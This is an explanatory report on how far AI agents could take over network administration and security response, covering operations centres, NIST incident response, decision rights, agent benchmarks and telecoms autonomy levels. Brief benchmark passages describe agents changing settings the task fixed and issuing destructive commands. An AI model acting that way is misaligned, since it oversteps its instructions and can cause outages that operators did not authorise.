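# Could AI systems take over network administration and security response from human IT leadership?

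## Network administration, security response and the people in charge of them

Network administration means configuring, monitoring and repairing the equipment that connects an organisation's computers to one another and to the internet. This equipment is mainly routers and switches, which pass traffic along, and firewalls, which allow or block traffic according to a list of rules. Security response means detecting attacks on those computers and networks, stopping them and restoring whatever they damaged. In a small firm, one person may do both. Larger companies and public bodies usually have a team for each, and executives above the teams set the budget, rules and priorities.

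Software has done part of the work of network administration and security response for decades. AI agents are a newer development. An agent is a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to read and write ordinary language and computer code, that works in a loop, using tools to inspect and change systems until it determines that the task is done. It can read an alarm, look up the latest changes, log in to a router and issue the commands that an engineer would have typed. How much of the job agents could take over depends on what it involves, which few people outside the trade see.

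### The network operations centre

A network operations centre, or NOC, is the team that monitors a network and repairs its faults. CENIC, which runs California's research and education network, keeps engineers on duty around the clock. Monitoring tools raise an alarm when a problem appears, and members report failures on their side. An engineer then opens a ticket, which tracks the problem until it is resolved, and starts troubleshooting. In 2016 the team assessed 85,410 alarms and processed 19,803 new tickets, or about 230 alarms and 54 tickets a day. CENIC says that under 1% of tickets are escalated to a higher level.

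Repair is only part of network administration. In the same year, CENIC's engineers carried out 1,516 maintenance procedures and brought 196 new devices and 289 new circuits into service. Rutgers' *Network Operations Center (NOC) Services* also lists maintaining domain names and allocating internet addresses across the university, which is clerical work in which mistakes can have serious consequences.

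Network operations centres (NOCs) organise their staff by the difficulty of the problems they handle. GlobalNOC's *Operations* describes the centre that Indiana University runs for research and education networks. Its service desk watches the network and coordinates engineers, vendors and users. Network engineers diagnose and fix incidents, more senior engineers look for the root cause of recurring faults, and planners work on capacity and new services. The Connecticut Education Network's *Escalation Process* (2022) describes a similar system, in which callers ring one number and the NOC passes hard cases to second-tier technical support and then to third-tier staff on call.

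Companies that run large online services have a related discipline, site reliability engineering (SRE), which keeps those services available. Like network administrators, site reliability engineers are on call and track down faults, but more often in software than in cables and routers.

### The security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) examines security alerts and responds to attacks. The alerts come from intrusion detection systems, which inspect network traffic for signs of an attack, and from firewalls, operating systems and applications. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers logs from all of these, looks for suspicious combinations of events and ranks the resulting alerts by priority.

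*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four tiers of staff. Suppose an employee's account triggers an alert by logging in from two continents within an hour. A Tier 1 analyst, often a junior, triages the alert, deciding whether it deserves investigation and how urgently. The analyst checks how important the account is and whether the login addresses appear in lists of known threats. If the login still looks wrong, a Tier 2 analyst investigates in depth and begins to fix the problem. Tier 3, the most experienced analysts, handle major incidents and search for intruders that no alert has revealed. Tier 4 manages the centre and deals with regulatory requirements. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adds that Tier 4 makes the high-level decisions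 in a crisis such as an outbreak of ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays.

Most alerts are false positives, triggered by something harmless. The exact share is unclear, since Mohsin and colleagues give 80%, 90% and "up to 99%" in different places in the same article. They also cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them for lack of time. Tier 1 work is therefore both monotonous and tense, and Habibzadeh and colleagues connect it with burnout and high staff turnover. They also cite an estimate that labour takes 80% of a SOC's budget. Understandably, people who want to automate security start with Tier 1.

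A security operations centre (SOC) needs permission to act as well as skill. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American non-profit that advises government on security, recommends that executives sign a charter that gives the SOC the authority to exist, obtain resources and make changes. According to MITRE, no two SOCs are organised in exactly the same way, and many small businesses have no standing team or buy the service from outside.

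### The stages of incident response

The standard American account of what happens during an attack is Special Publication 800-61 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the 2012 version in April 2025. It organises incident response under the six Functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework.

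Three of these Functions make up the response itself. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks. Respond covers acting on a detected incident, including containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for instance by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Recover covers restoring the systems and operations that the attack affected. The other three, Govern, Identify and Protect, cover the ongoing work of setting policy, understanding risks and maintaining safeguards. This work supports incident response but continues whether or not anyone is attacking. The organisation uses lessons from all six Functions to improve continuously.

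The 2012 version had a simpler cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents used to be fairly rare, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. They dropped the cycle because incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so organisations cannot wait until the end of an incident to apply what they learn. The old phases map easily onto the new Functions, and Nelson and colleagues let organisations use whichever model suits them.

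The passages on authority matter more than the diagram for working out who could delegate what to an AI system. Nelson and colleagues expect an incident response policy to name the roles that may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Incident handlers verify and analyse the incident and act to limit the damage, but leadership may reserve the decisions with the largest consequences, such as shutting down a critical service.

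### The executives

Three job titles are common at the top of an organisation's IT function. The chief information officer (CIO) directs all of the organisation's IT. EBSCO's *Computer and Information Systems Manager* describes the chief technology officer (CTO) as assessing new technologies and working out whether the organisation would benefit from them. According to FEDIP's *Chief Information Security Officer*, a British role profile, the chief information security officer (CISO) writes the security strategy, leads the organisation in carrying it out and evaluates how mature its defences are. MITRE reports that a security operations centre (SOC) is most often under the CIO or the CISO.

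IT managers' duties vary more than their job titles suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Systems Managers* notes that they depend on the size and structure of the organisation. The typical duties it lists are managerial rather than hands-on: justifying project funding, deciding how many staff a department needs, and negotiating with vendors.

### The loop behind all operational work

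People handle a dead circuit and a stolen password through the same loop. They observe, diagnose, decide, act and verify. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this loop with an online service that becomes slow after a routine software update.

An engineer sees that response times have crossed a limit. To diagnose the fault, the engineer checks what changed recently and runs a few queries to distinguish between possible explanations. Diagnosis includes localisation, which means identifying the component and the change or defect that caused the fault. The engineer then decides whether to switch off a new feature, send the traffic elsewhere, or wait. The engineer applies the chosen remedy to a small part of the system first to limit the blast radius, the set of devices, services and users that the action would harm if it went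 wrong. The engineer then watches the response times. If they get worse, the engineer performs a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the remedy, and starts the loop again.

Bilal and colleagues describe the loop as a control problem. At time $t$ the system has a true state, $x_t$, which nobody sees directly. The operator sees only $o_t$, the logs, measurements and test results that the state produces, which may be incomplete or misleading. The operator then takes an action, $a_t$. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, but not which one will follow. Verification means measuring the gap between the state the operator wanted and the system's true state.

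The operator may choose $a_t$ only from a permitted set, $\mathcal{A}_k$, which represents the operator's authority. Bilal and colleagues build this set from read-only tools (such as a log search), write tools (such as a command that changes a router), and gates, which are the checks and approvals an action must pass before it takes effect. An agent with only read tools can do little direct harm if it is wrong, provided that somebody checks its conclusions before acting on them. If the agent also has write tools, a wrong diagnosis can cause an outage.

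### Four kinds of automation

Automation has entered this loop at different points, and most large organisations now use several kinds of it together. The table shows who or what does each step.

| | Observe | Diagnose | Decide | Act | Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripts and runbooks | person | person | person | script | person |
| Rule-based orchestration | software | software, for known patterns | person, in advance, by writing the rule | software | software, where the rule includes a check |
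| Machine-learning analytics (AIOps) | software | software suggests | person | person | person |
| AI agents | agent | agent | agent, within its permissions | agent | agent |

A runbook, which security teams call a playbook, is a written or scripted procedure for a known kind of incident. The simplest runbooks are lists of steps for a person to follow. Engineers turn the repetitive steps into scripts, but a person still has to recognise the situation, start the script and monitor it. Bilal and colleagues point out that runbooks lag behind changes in the systems they describe, so a procedure that was correct last year may now be harmful.

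Rule-based orchestration software carries out a fixed sequence of actions when an event matches a condition, so nobody has to start the script. Security teams buy this as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A SOAR playbook for phishing (fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up passwords) might block the sender's address, cut off the affected laptop and revoke the user's access within seconds. It can act this quickly because the person who wrote the rule decided the response in advance, so an attack that person did not foresee matches either no condition or the wrong one.

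AIOps, artificial intelligence for IT operations, covers detection and diagnosis. A machine-learning model trained on ordinary logs and measurements can flag departures from the usual pattern, group related alarms or rank probable causes. Bilal and colleagues also apply the term to repair, whereas Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, an account of network operations at Microsoft's Azure cloud, reserves it for systems that recommend while people decide. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes analytics from agents.

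AI agents can handle an incident from classifying it to testing the fix. Malik's system divides this work among four agents. An intake agent classifies the incident and checks whether the system may handle it alone. A planning agent picks the most likely cause and writes a plan with conditions for success and for giving up. An execution agent records the state of the equipment and carries out the plan step by step. A verification agent tests the result and triggers a rollback if the tests fail. If any agent does not respond in time, the case goes to a human.

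An agent decides what to do during an incident, using the evidence it has gathered, whereas a SOAR playbook follows a rule that someone wrote months earlier and can show to anyone. The agent can therefore attempt a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also choose an action that nobody considered. In practice the two overlap. Malik's planning agent, for example, draws on structured playbooks that the system's designers derived from how engineers resolved earlier incidents.

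### What "taking over" can mean

Suppose a supplier needs to reach a company's invoicing server. An AI agent reads the request, finds the firewall blocking the connection, writes a rule to let the supplier's address through and tests it against company policy. The network manager reads the rule and authorises it. Six months later, an intruder who has broken into the supplier's systems uses the permitted connection to copy customer records. The agent did the task, but the manager held the decision right, which is the recognised authority to make a given decision for an organisation. The company bears the accountability, which is the duty to answer for the decision, including to courts and regulators.

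A company can assign tasks, decision rights and accountability separately. It might stop asking the manager about rules that open one connection to a supplier on an approved list. The agent would then hold the decision right for that class of change until the company took it back, but accountability would not have moved. Or the agent might decide which machines to disconnect after a break-in, while a technician does the task of unplugging them. A claim that AI "runs" a network could describe any of these arrangements.

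Organisations already let outsiders make decisions for which they remain answerable themselves. Many hire a managed security provider to watch their systems, and Nelson and colleagues advise them to specify in the contract what the provider may do on its own, such as immediately deactivating a service to contain an attack. The framework behind their guidance still makes the organisation's leadership "responsible and accountable" for cybersecurity risk. Unlike an AI agent, a provider can sign the contract and pay damages under it. Malik, whose system acts without a person for some categories of incident, says an organisation has to define clearly who owns and is accountable for agents' decisions.

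Two common arrangements fall between a manager who approves everything and an agent that nobody watches. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Malik's scheme for extending an agent's authority moves from prior approval to later review, which gives real control only when the action can be reversed. A technician can reconnect an isolated laptop in a minute but can't restore a wiped disk that has no backup.

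Mohsin and colleagues try to calculate how much freedom a system should have. They define autonomy as

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

where $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ its risk and $T$ the analyst's trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two $\lambda$ terms are weights. Complexity and risk pull autonomy down, and trust raises it again. The formula has an awkward consequence: at full trust the second term vanishes, and the system gets complete autonomy however dangerous the task. Mohsin and colleagues then set human involvement at $H = 1 - A$, as if every gain for the machine were an equal loss for the person. The firewall change does not fit on that scale, because the agent did nearly all the work and the manager still had the whole decision.

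## Configuring and running networks

Opening a firewall to one supplier takes one rule on one device. Many other changes involve several routers whose settings have to agree, and commands that every router accepts can still send traffic the wrong way. Engineers therefore turn the goal into commands, check them, apply them to a small part of the network, and check what happened. An AI agent could do any of this work, but a mistake does far more harm at some stages than at others.

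### From a stated intent to device commands

A change starts with an intent, a statement of what the network should do. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on emulated routers, gives a complete example. Four routers form a ring in which Core connects to Aria and Brick, and both of those connect to Eason. The intent covers three small networks behind Core. Traffic for the first must enter Core through its link with Brick. Brick must reach the second through Eason and Aria instead of its direct link to Core. Eason must not be able to reach the third, but Aria and Brick must still be able to.

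The intent doesn't specify which commands to enter. The routers choose paths using a routing protocol, a set of rules for exchanging information about which networks each can reach. This ring uses RIP, an old and simple protocol that prefers the path with the fewest hops and treats a distance of 16 as unreachable. An engineer can therefore steer traffic by making a path look longer than it is. The agent configured Core to add five hops to the distance it advertised to Aria for the first network, so that Aria would send traffic for that network the other way around the ring.

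Software has been reducing this kind of typing for years. In software-defined networking, a central program called the controller determines where traffic goes and sends instructions to the routers and switches, which would otherwise determine this individually. An engineer can then change a policy once instead of logging in to every device.

Intent-based networking automates the translation as well. *Navigating autonomous networks*, a study that the IBM Institute for Business Value published in September 2025 with TM Forum, an association of telecoms companies and their suppliers, describes how operators define the outcome and the automation works out how to reach it and makes the changes. A closed loop then compares measurements from the network with the desired outcome and adjusts the settings when the two differ.

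An intent can last much longer than the actions that serve it. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a paper from the NGMN Alliance, an association of mobile operators, gives a delay of 15 milliseconds as an example of an intent. The immediate goal might be to move some traffic to another link now and back an hour later. Conventional automation handles such goals through fixed rules, so staff have to change a workflow or write a new script whenever a problem arises that the rules don't cover.

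The NGMN Alliance expects language models to help most with ambiguous requests and with problems that span several systems. It also expects agents to use existing controllers and scripts as tools, not replace them. In a network with a controller, then, the agent may never send commands to routers directly.

### Checking a change before it goes live

The run on the four routers soon went wrong. To cut Eason off from the third network, the agent configured Core to advertise a distance of 16 to Aria. After waiting 30 seconds for the routers to exchange the new distances, the agent found that Aria could no longer reach the third network, Eason could still reach it through Brick, and traffic for the first network was back on the wrong link. Core could hold only one such setting for that link and direction, so the new command had replaced the earlier one without an error message.

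The agent restored the first setting, moved the block to Eason and finished in 19 of its 20 permitted turns. The mistake was harmless in an emulator, but on a live network Aria's users would have lost a service while the agent looked for the cause.

Formal configuration checking can find such errors in advance. Checkers such as Batfish, which is widely used, read every device's configuration files and compute where traffic would go, without touching the equipment. Engineers write their requirements as true-or-false statements, such as "router A can reach this block of addresses" or "router B's traffic to it passes through router C", and the checker lists the statements that the new files would break. A checker that modeled RIP well and was given the three parts of the intent would have reported the lost setting before any router received it.

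*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) notes that formal tools remain unusable on many real networks because they model complex behaviour incompletely and sometimes inaccurately. Analysing configuration files alone also misses short-lived faults and poor performance. And a checker tests only the requirements that somebody has written down, which on an old network may be a small part of what people rely on.

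Another approach is to try out changes on a digital twin, a software replica of the live network that engineers keep up to date. If the replica runs the vendors' own router software, as the emulator in NetConfArena does, it reproduces quirks like the overwritten setting. The NGMN Alliance lists validation on digital twins among the things operators need before they can adopt agents at commercial scale. However, a twin that lags behind the real network gives false assurance, and large operators have a lot of network to copy.

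### Staged rollout and checking afterwards

A change that passes these checks should still go to a small part of the network first. A retailer with forty shops might update one of them at night, watch it through the next morning and then do the rest in groups. The engineer saves the old configuration in case it has to be restored. But a bad network change can cut the connection the engineer needs to reverse it, so many routers offer a timed commit, which restores the old configuration unless the engineer confirms the new one within a few minutes.

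Repeating a safe change can also cause trouble. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gives an example with four lines of configuration. One line silences all of a router's ports towards its neighbours, and the next reopens the one it needs. This does no harm on a new router, but if an automated system later reapplies the same lines to correct drift in the settings, the router briefly goes silent and its neighbour may drop the connection. Engineers call a change idempotent when applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and *NetAgentBench* includes this property in its test.

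Checking a network change means confirming that it had its intended effect and that everything else still works. A few commands are usually enough to confirm the intended effect. Checking everything else is open-ended because nobody has a list of everything a large network does. The tests of AI agents are weak at detecting damage elsewhere in the network.

### How agents perform on test networks

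Liu and colleagues built 96 task templates from configuration exercises in vendors' manuals, tutorials and community labs. They filled in each template five times with different addresses, names and other details to make 480 tasks. The tasks range from basic routing to the private networks that telecoms carriers sell to companies.

An agent can read the routers' configurations, change them, run diagnostic commands, wait, or submit its work. It has 20 turns. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves, so the agent may use any commands that produce the right result. Liu and colleagues tested four models in a total of 3,840 runs. They ran each model with its "thinking" mode off and on, which lets the model write out its reasoning before it acts when turned on.

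| Model | Test score, thinking off | Pass rate, thinking off | Test score, thinking on | Pass rate, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.961 | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.738 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.914 | 0.656 | 0.933 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.656 | 0.233 | 0.728 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.337 | 0.046 | 0.457 | 0.094 |

The test score is the average share of tests that a finished network passes, and the pass rate is the share of tasks in which the network passes every test. An agent that passes six of seven tests on a task scores 0.86 but still fails the task. The pass rate matters more to an operator, because a single failed test can mean that a company's backup link doesn't work.

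How the runs ended is more encouraging. In the best setting, the agent submitted a correct network in 73.1% of runs and a faulty one in 3.3%. In the other 23.5% it ran out of turns, and by subtraction about half of those networks were correct. So when this agent declared a task finished, it was wrong about once in 23 times. An operator could send every unfinished run back to an engineer, provided something first undid the partial changes.

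Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four types. One is knowledge deficiency. For example, an agent that had to summarise routes in RIP borrowed a workaround from other protocols, and its extra commands disturbed settings that the task required. Another is specification deviation, in which the agent changes something that the task had fixed. One agent replaced the given addresses with its own scheme, which was consistent but failed the tests that looked for the original addresses.

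Unproductive hesitation means that the agent keeps running diagnostic commands until it has too few turns left to do the work. Premature abandonment means that it submits after an error instead of trying again. Abandonment explains much of why DeepSeek V4 Pro unexpectedly did worse with thinking on. In 7.9% of the runs with thinking on, the agent submitted without attempting any configuration. Sometimes it had issued several actions in one turn, received an error because the interface allows only one, and ended the run.

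Some of these failures could be prevented without a better model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the software around the model could keep a list of unfinished goals and refuse any command that overwrites an address specified in the task. Refusing such commands would have stopped the invented address scheme before it reached a router.

The figure of 0.852 is only a rough guide to performance on live networks. The test networks are small, and the tasks leave out rollback and equipment from several vendors. The hidden tests check for unwanted side effects, but only those the task explicitly forbade, so an agent could pass while leaking routes to a neighbour or breaking a connection elsewhere. These gaps inflate the figure. But Liu and colleagues tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the strongest agents available in late 2026 may well do better.

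NetAgentBench reports much worse results. Twabi and colleagues tested four models on five tasks matched in difficulty to three professional networking certificates, allowing up to 100 turns or 30 minutes. GPT-5, the best of the four, succeeded in 24% of its runs, with rates of 60% on the basic task, 13.3% on the intermediate tasks and 16.7% on the expert tasks. The other three models almost never succeeded on the intermediate or expert tasks.

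They also counted "meltdowns", which include repeating one command four times in a row, issuing three destructive commands in a span of five, and submitting work that is mostly wrong. GPT-5 had them most often, in 38.7% of its runs, partly because it attempted more than the other models. Llama 3.3 had them least often, but it stopped after fewer than four turns on average, having done little.

Five tasks provide little support for a general conclusion. Twabi and colleagues state that they repeated each task 25 times, but 75 runs per model on five tasks is 15 repetitions of each, which also fits the reported percentages. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its result is a poor guide to current models. The paper's explanation for the results on intermediate tasks will probably remain valid for longer: each step depends on the one before it, so an early error spoils everything that follows.

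### Repairing a broken configuration

Asadli and colleagues tested agents on much larger networks, with up to 754 devices and 200,000 lines of configuration. Each of their 231 scenarios contains one to eight faults. These affect less than 1% of the lines on average, so the agent has to find a few lines among tens of thousands, but they can cause the network to fail up to half of its requirements.

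Their main measure counts requirements. If $F$ is the number of broken requirements that the agent restores, $U$ the number it leaves broken and $R$ the number of healthy ones it breaks, then

$$\text{fix score} = \frac{F}{F+U+R}, \qquad \text{regression rate} = \frac{R}{F+U+R}$$

Suppose a fault breaks ten requirements, and the agent restores six of them but breaks two others. Its fix score is 6/12, or 50%, and its regression rate is 2/12, or about 17%.

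The best fix score was 49%, from GPT-5 mini, a small model. Without access to the checker Batfish during the repair, GPT-5 mini had a fix score of 45.2% and a regression rate of 4.4%. With access, its regression rate fell to 1.3%, but its fix score also fell, to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues think the extra checking made the agent more cautious in its edits. GPT-5 mini reached 49% when it had Batfish and was given the whole configuration at the start, and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. Batfish also lowered the regression rate of the much weaker Qwen3.5 9B, from 5.6% to 2.9%.

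Most operators would probably accept a few unrepaired faults if that meant fewer new ones, because an engineer can finish an incomplete repair. But the checker had an easier job in the experiment than it would on a real network. It had the same list of requirements that Asadli and colleagues used to grade the result, whereas a real operator's list has gaps.

### What a checker adds

Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an operator gives an agent ten changes in one night, each with NetConfArena's best pass rate and each independent of the others. The probability that all ten succeed is

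$$0.852^{10} \approx 0.20$$

Now suppose a checker stops 95% of the bad changes. (The 95% is invented for the example.) The probability that any one change is bad and gets past the checker is $0.148 \times 0.05 = 0.0074$. The probability that no bad change reaches the network is then

$$(1 - 0.0074)^{10} \approx 0.93$$

The checker makes bad changes much less likely to reach the network, but it doesn't complete any more of the work. On four nights out of five, an engineer still has to finish at least one change. Some bad changes would also still get past the checker. CENIC's engineers carried out 1,516 maintenance procedures in 2016, and at these rates about 11 bad changes would have reached its network that year.

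The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. An agent that misreads the addressing plan may misread it in all ten changes, and if nobody wrote down the relevant requirement, the checker will pass all ten. More nights would then pass without errors, but the nights with errors would have many more of them.

### Levels of autonomy in telecoms networks

Telecoms operators have the most experience of handing live networks to software, and they measure how autonomous a network is on TM Forum's scale. The IBM Institute for Business Value gives the definitions, shortened here.

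| Level | Name | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring; people do everything else |
| 1 | Assisted | Carries out set, repetitive subtasks |
| 2 | Partial | Runs closed loops for certain units, under fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional | Senses changes and adjusts itself in certain parts of the network |
| 4 | Highly autonomous | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
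| 5 | Fully autonomous | Runs closed loops across all services and parts, for their whole life |

A claim of Level 4 covers only some of the work of running a network. TM Forum's scale applies Level 4 to "select scenarios" and Level 5 to "all scenarios" (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as managing faults in the radio network. Within a scenario, a Level 4 system observes, analyses, decides and acts, while people still help set the objective.

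NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, obtained the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026, with the equipment maker Ericsson. The validation covers a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. According to Ericsson, an AI agent predicts the degradation, finds the cause, and makes and applies a fix, with automatic rollback. No person intervenes "in the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News advises readers to ask what falls outside that flow, how often that happens and who is on duty when it does.

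In November 2025, TM Forum presented 37 certificates for progress towards Level 4, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation* (2025) reported 35 certificates, covering 21 operators' networks. Eleven of the 21 operators were provincial branches of China Mobile or China Telecom, so the certificates represent fewer than 21 separate companies.

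Whole networks are much further behind. The IBM study surveyed 200 telecoms executives in six countries, and the average level across their networks was 1.9. Only 6% reported Level 4, and 73% put their companies at Level 2 or below. An operator can hold a certificate for one scenario while people run nearly everything else.

Other surveys had similar results. In TM Forum's survey of 80 companies, 21% of respondents reported Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence* reports that more than two thirds of operators are at Level 2 or below. Accenture was more pessimistic, placing 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network. Much of this data comes from companies grading themselves, and TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective.

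Vendors think even the modest grades are generous. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Kailem Anderson of the software vendor Blue Planet says operators have "probably bumped up where they are" in public, to between Levels 3 and 4. One very large North American carrier has privately admitted to being between Levels 1 and 2. His colleague Gabriele Di Piazza argues that automating a single function shouldn't count as Level 4. Blue Planet sells automation, so it benefits if operators feel behind, but the survey averages also suggest that they are.

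The figures for reported gains come from the operators themselves. China Mobile says Level 4 in its network operations centres (NOCs) cut back-office maintenance staff by more than 30% and average repair times by 30%. Even so, the research firm TeckNexus found that none of the 50 operators it follows had removed the human reviewer from exceptional cases.

The IBM study found that many parts of the network settle at Level 3 because gaps in the data or regulation outweigh the extra return from Level 4. Michael Hanson of the American carrier Verizon says people there stay in the loop until measurements show that an action consistently has the right outcome. The system then does it alone while people monitor it. Bad records slow this handover. Susan White of the vendor Netcracker told Fierce Network that if a company's equipment inventories disagree with one another, its agents work from wrong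 information.

### A production system at Baidu

The best-documented field result is for a narrow job, managing the optical links that connect machines in data centres. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that manage millions of these fibre connections in the AI data centres of the Chinese company Baidu. A link that degrades briefly can interrupt hours of model training.

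The agents examine only a small share of the links. Fixed rules first pick out abnormal measurements, and a conventional machine-learning model then ranks the links by risk of failure. For the riskiest links, the agents assess the danger, locate the fault, diagnose the cause and suggest a remedy. People review critical operations.

Over ten weeks on Baidu's live network, the system reached an F1 score of 97.7%, and fault incidents fell by more than 60%. F1 combines the share of predicted failures that were real with the share of real failures that the system predicted, and is high only if both are. The score measures how well the whole pipeline, including the parts without a language model, predicted failures, not how many faults agents repaired. The fall in incidents excludes failed fans, failed power supplies and device crashes. Su and colleagues, some of whom work at Baidu, describe no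 comparison group of links without the system, so other improvements may account for some of the fall.

Surprisingly, the agents run on Qwen3 8B, which passed fewer than one task in ten in NetConfArena. Su and colleagues trained it further on about 1,000 past faults with worked explanations and added a memory of resolved cases. It then beat DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger general model, by 47.6% at finding root causes. This job is very different from the NetConfArena tasks, but the contrast in results suggests that an operator with years of good fault records can get useful work from a weak model, as long as the job is narrow and other software does the first sorting.

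### When automated parts interfere with one another

Older automation has a longer track record in live networks, and it can fail in ways that no check of an individual change would catch. On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a major outage in its Northern Virginia region. In its published account, Amazon traces the outage to the programs that maintain the address record other systems use to find DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend.

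One program, the planner, regularly produced plans listing the addresses of working equipment. Copies of another program, the enactor, applied the plans independently, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. That night one enactor was unusually slow. It had confirmed at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, a faster enactor had applied a much newer plan. The slow enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The fast enactor's routine clean-up then deleted the old plan as out of date, which emptied the record.

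The automation could not repair an empty record, so engineers restored it by hand. The database was back within about three hours, but services that depended on it took much longer to recover. Amazon switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

No language model was involved. Both plans were valid when the planner produced them, so checking either plan in advance would have found nothing wrong. The damage came from the delay between checking the system's state and acting on it. AI agents tend to lengthen that delay because they may spend minutes reading and reasoning between looking at a network and changing it. An operator with several agents, or with one agent and some older scripts, needs a control that rechecks the state at the moment of each change and rejects the change if anything relevant is different.

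## Diagnosing and repairing faults in live services

Checks on changes don't prevent every fault, so site reliability engineers also have to repair services while customers are using them. A large online service usually consists of microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network. Each does one job, such as showing a catalogue or taking a payment. Kubernetes, the software that commonly runs them, spreads copies of each program across a group of machines and restarts copies that crash. When one microservice fails, others that depend on it may fail too, so the first alarm can come from a program that isn't itself faulty.

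### From alert to confirmed recovery

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three demonstration services and recorded the outcome of every fault. In one case, the test software entered a wrong image tag for the checkout program of an online shop with 11 microservices. Kubernetes uses this tag to select which packaged version of a program to run. Four other faults were active at the time.

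The agent started work every two minutes with its own notes and the full list of alerts so far, but nobody told it that anything had broken. The alerts came from 44 fixed rules. One fires when more than 10% of the requests entering the shop fail for a minute, and another when a program has no working copies. The table shows what the agent could see and do.

| Step | What the agent sees | What it may do |
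| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Every alert so far, with its labels | Read |
| Grouping | A map of which programs call which | Report which alerts belong to one incident |
| Localisation | Measurements, logs, the paths of individual requests, current settings, source code | Report the program at fault and the exact change or setting responsible |
| Repair | The same | Restart, roll back, add copies, change a setting, or write and install a patch |
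| Recovery | Alerts and measurements after the repair | Mark the incident as resolved, or try something else |

The agent in this run, Keep-agent, combines a language model with Keep, an open-source program for managing alerts. Keep's rules grouped the alerts that named the same part of the shop. The model identified the checkout program and its image tag as the cause and rolled the program back three minutes after the fault began. Checkout recovered within another five minutes and stayed healthy until the test software removed the fault.

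Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, faced the same type of fault in another shop. It also found the right program, but then tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the test's safety rules blocked. By the time it tried a rollback, the fault had two minutes left to run, too little time for the repair to take effect.

### One fault at a time

Most tests of these agents are easier than that. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems, one incident at a time. The agent investigates, submits a diagnosis in ordinary language, repairs the system and submits again. A second language model grades the diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. The test software checks the repair by examining the system directly.

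Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Stratus, an agent researchers designed for this kind of work. The last column of the table shows results from runs with background noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated program restarting.

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
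| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every agent. All of them tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several runs, the agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance under investigation.

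Success rates dropped further on unfamiliar kinds of failure. On problems taken from older tests, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed and repaired the fault in 63.7% of runs, and Claude Code did so in 60.8%. On 13 problems of kinds that the older tests lacked, the rates were 17.9% and 28.2%. In one of the 13, a disk returned occasional read errors. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed examining the disk.

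Another new problem was a retry storm. Each program waited only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retried up to 30 times, so a short slowdown set off a flood of repeated requests that kept the system overloaded after the original cause had gone. This kind of self-sustaining failure is called metastable. To explain it, an agent has to connect the retry settings with the shortage of capacity, and no agent identified both.

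Thirteen problems are too few to give precise rates. Claude Code scored 48.7% on the same 13 with background noise, which should have made them harder. But without noise, all three stronger agents did much worse on the new failures than on the old ones, so the drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

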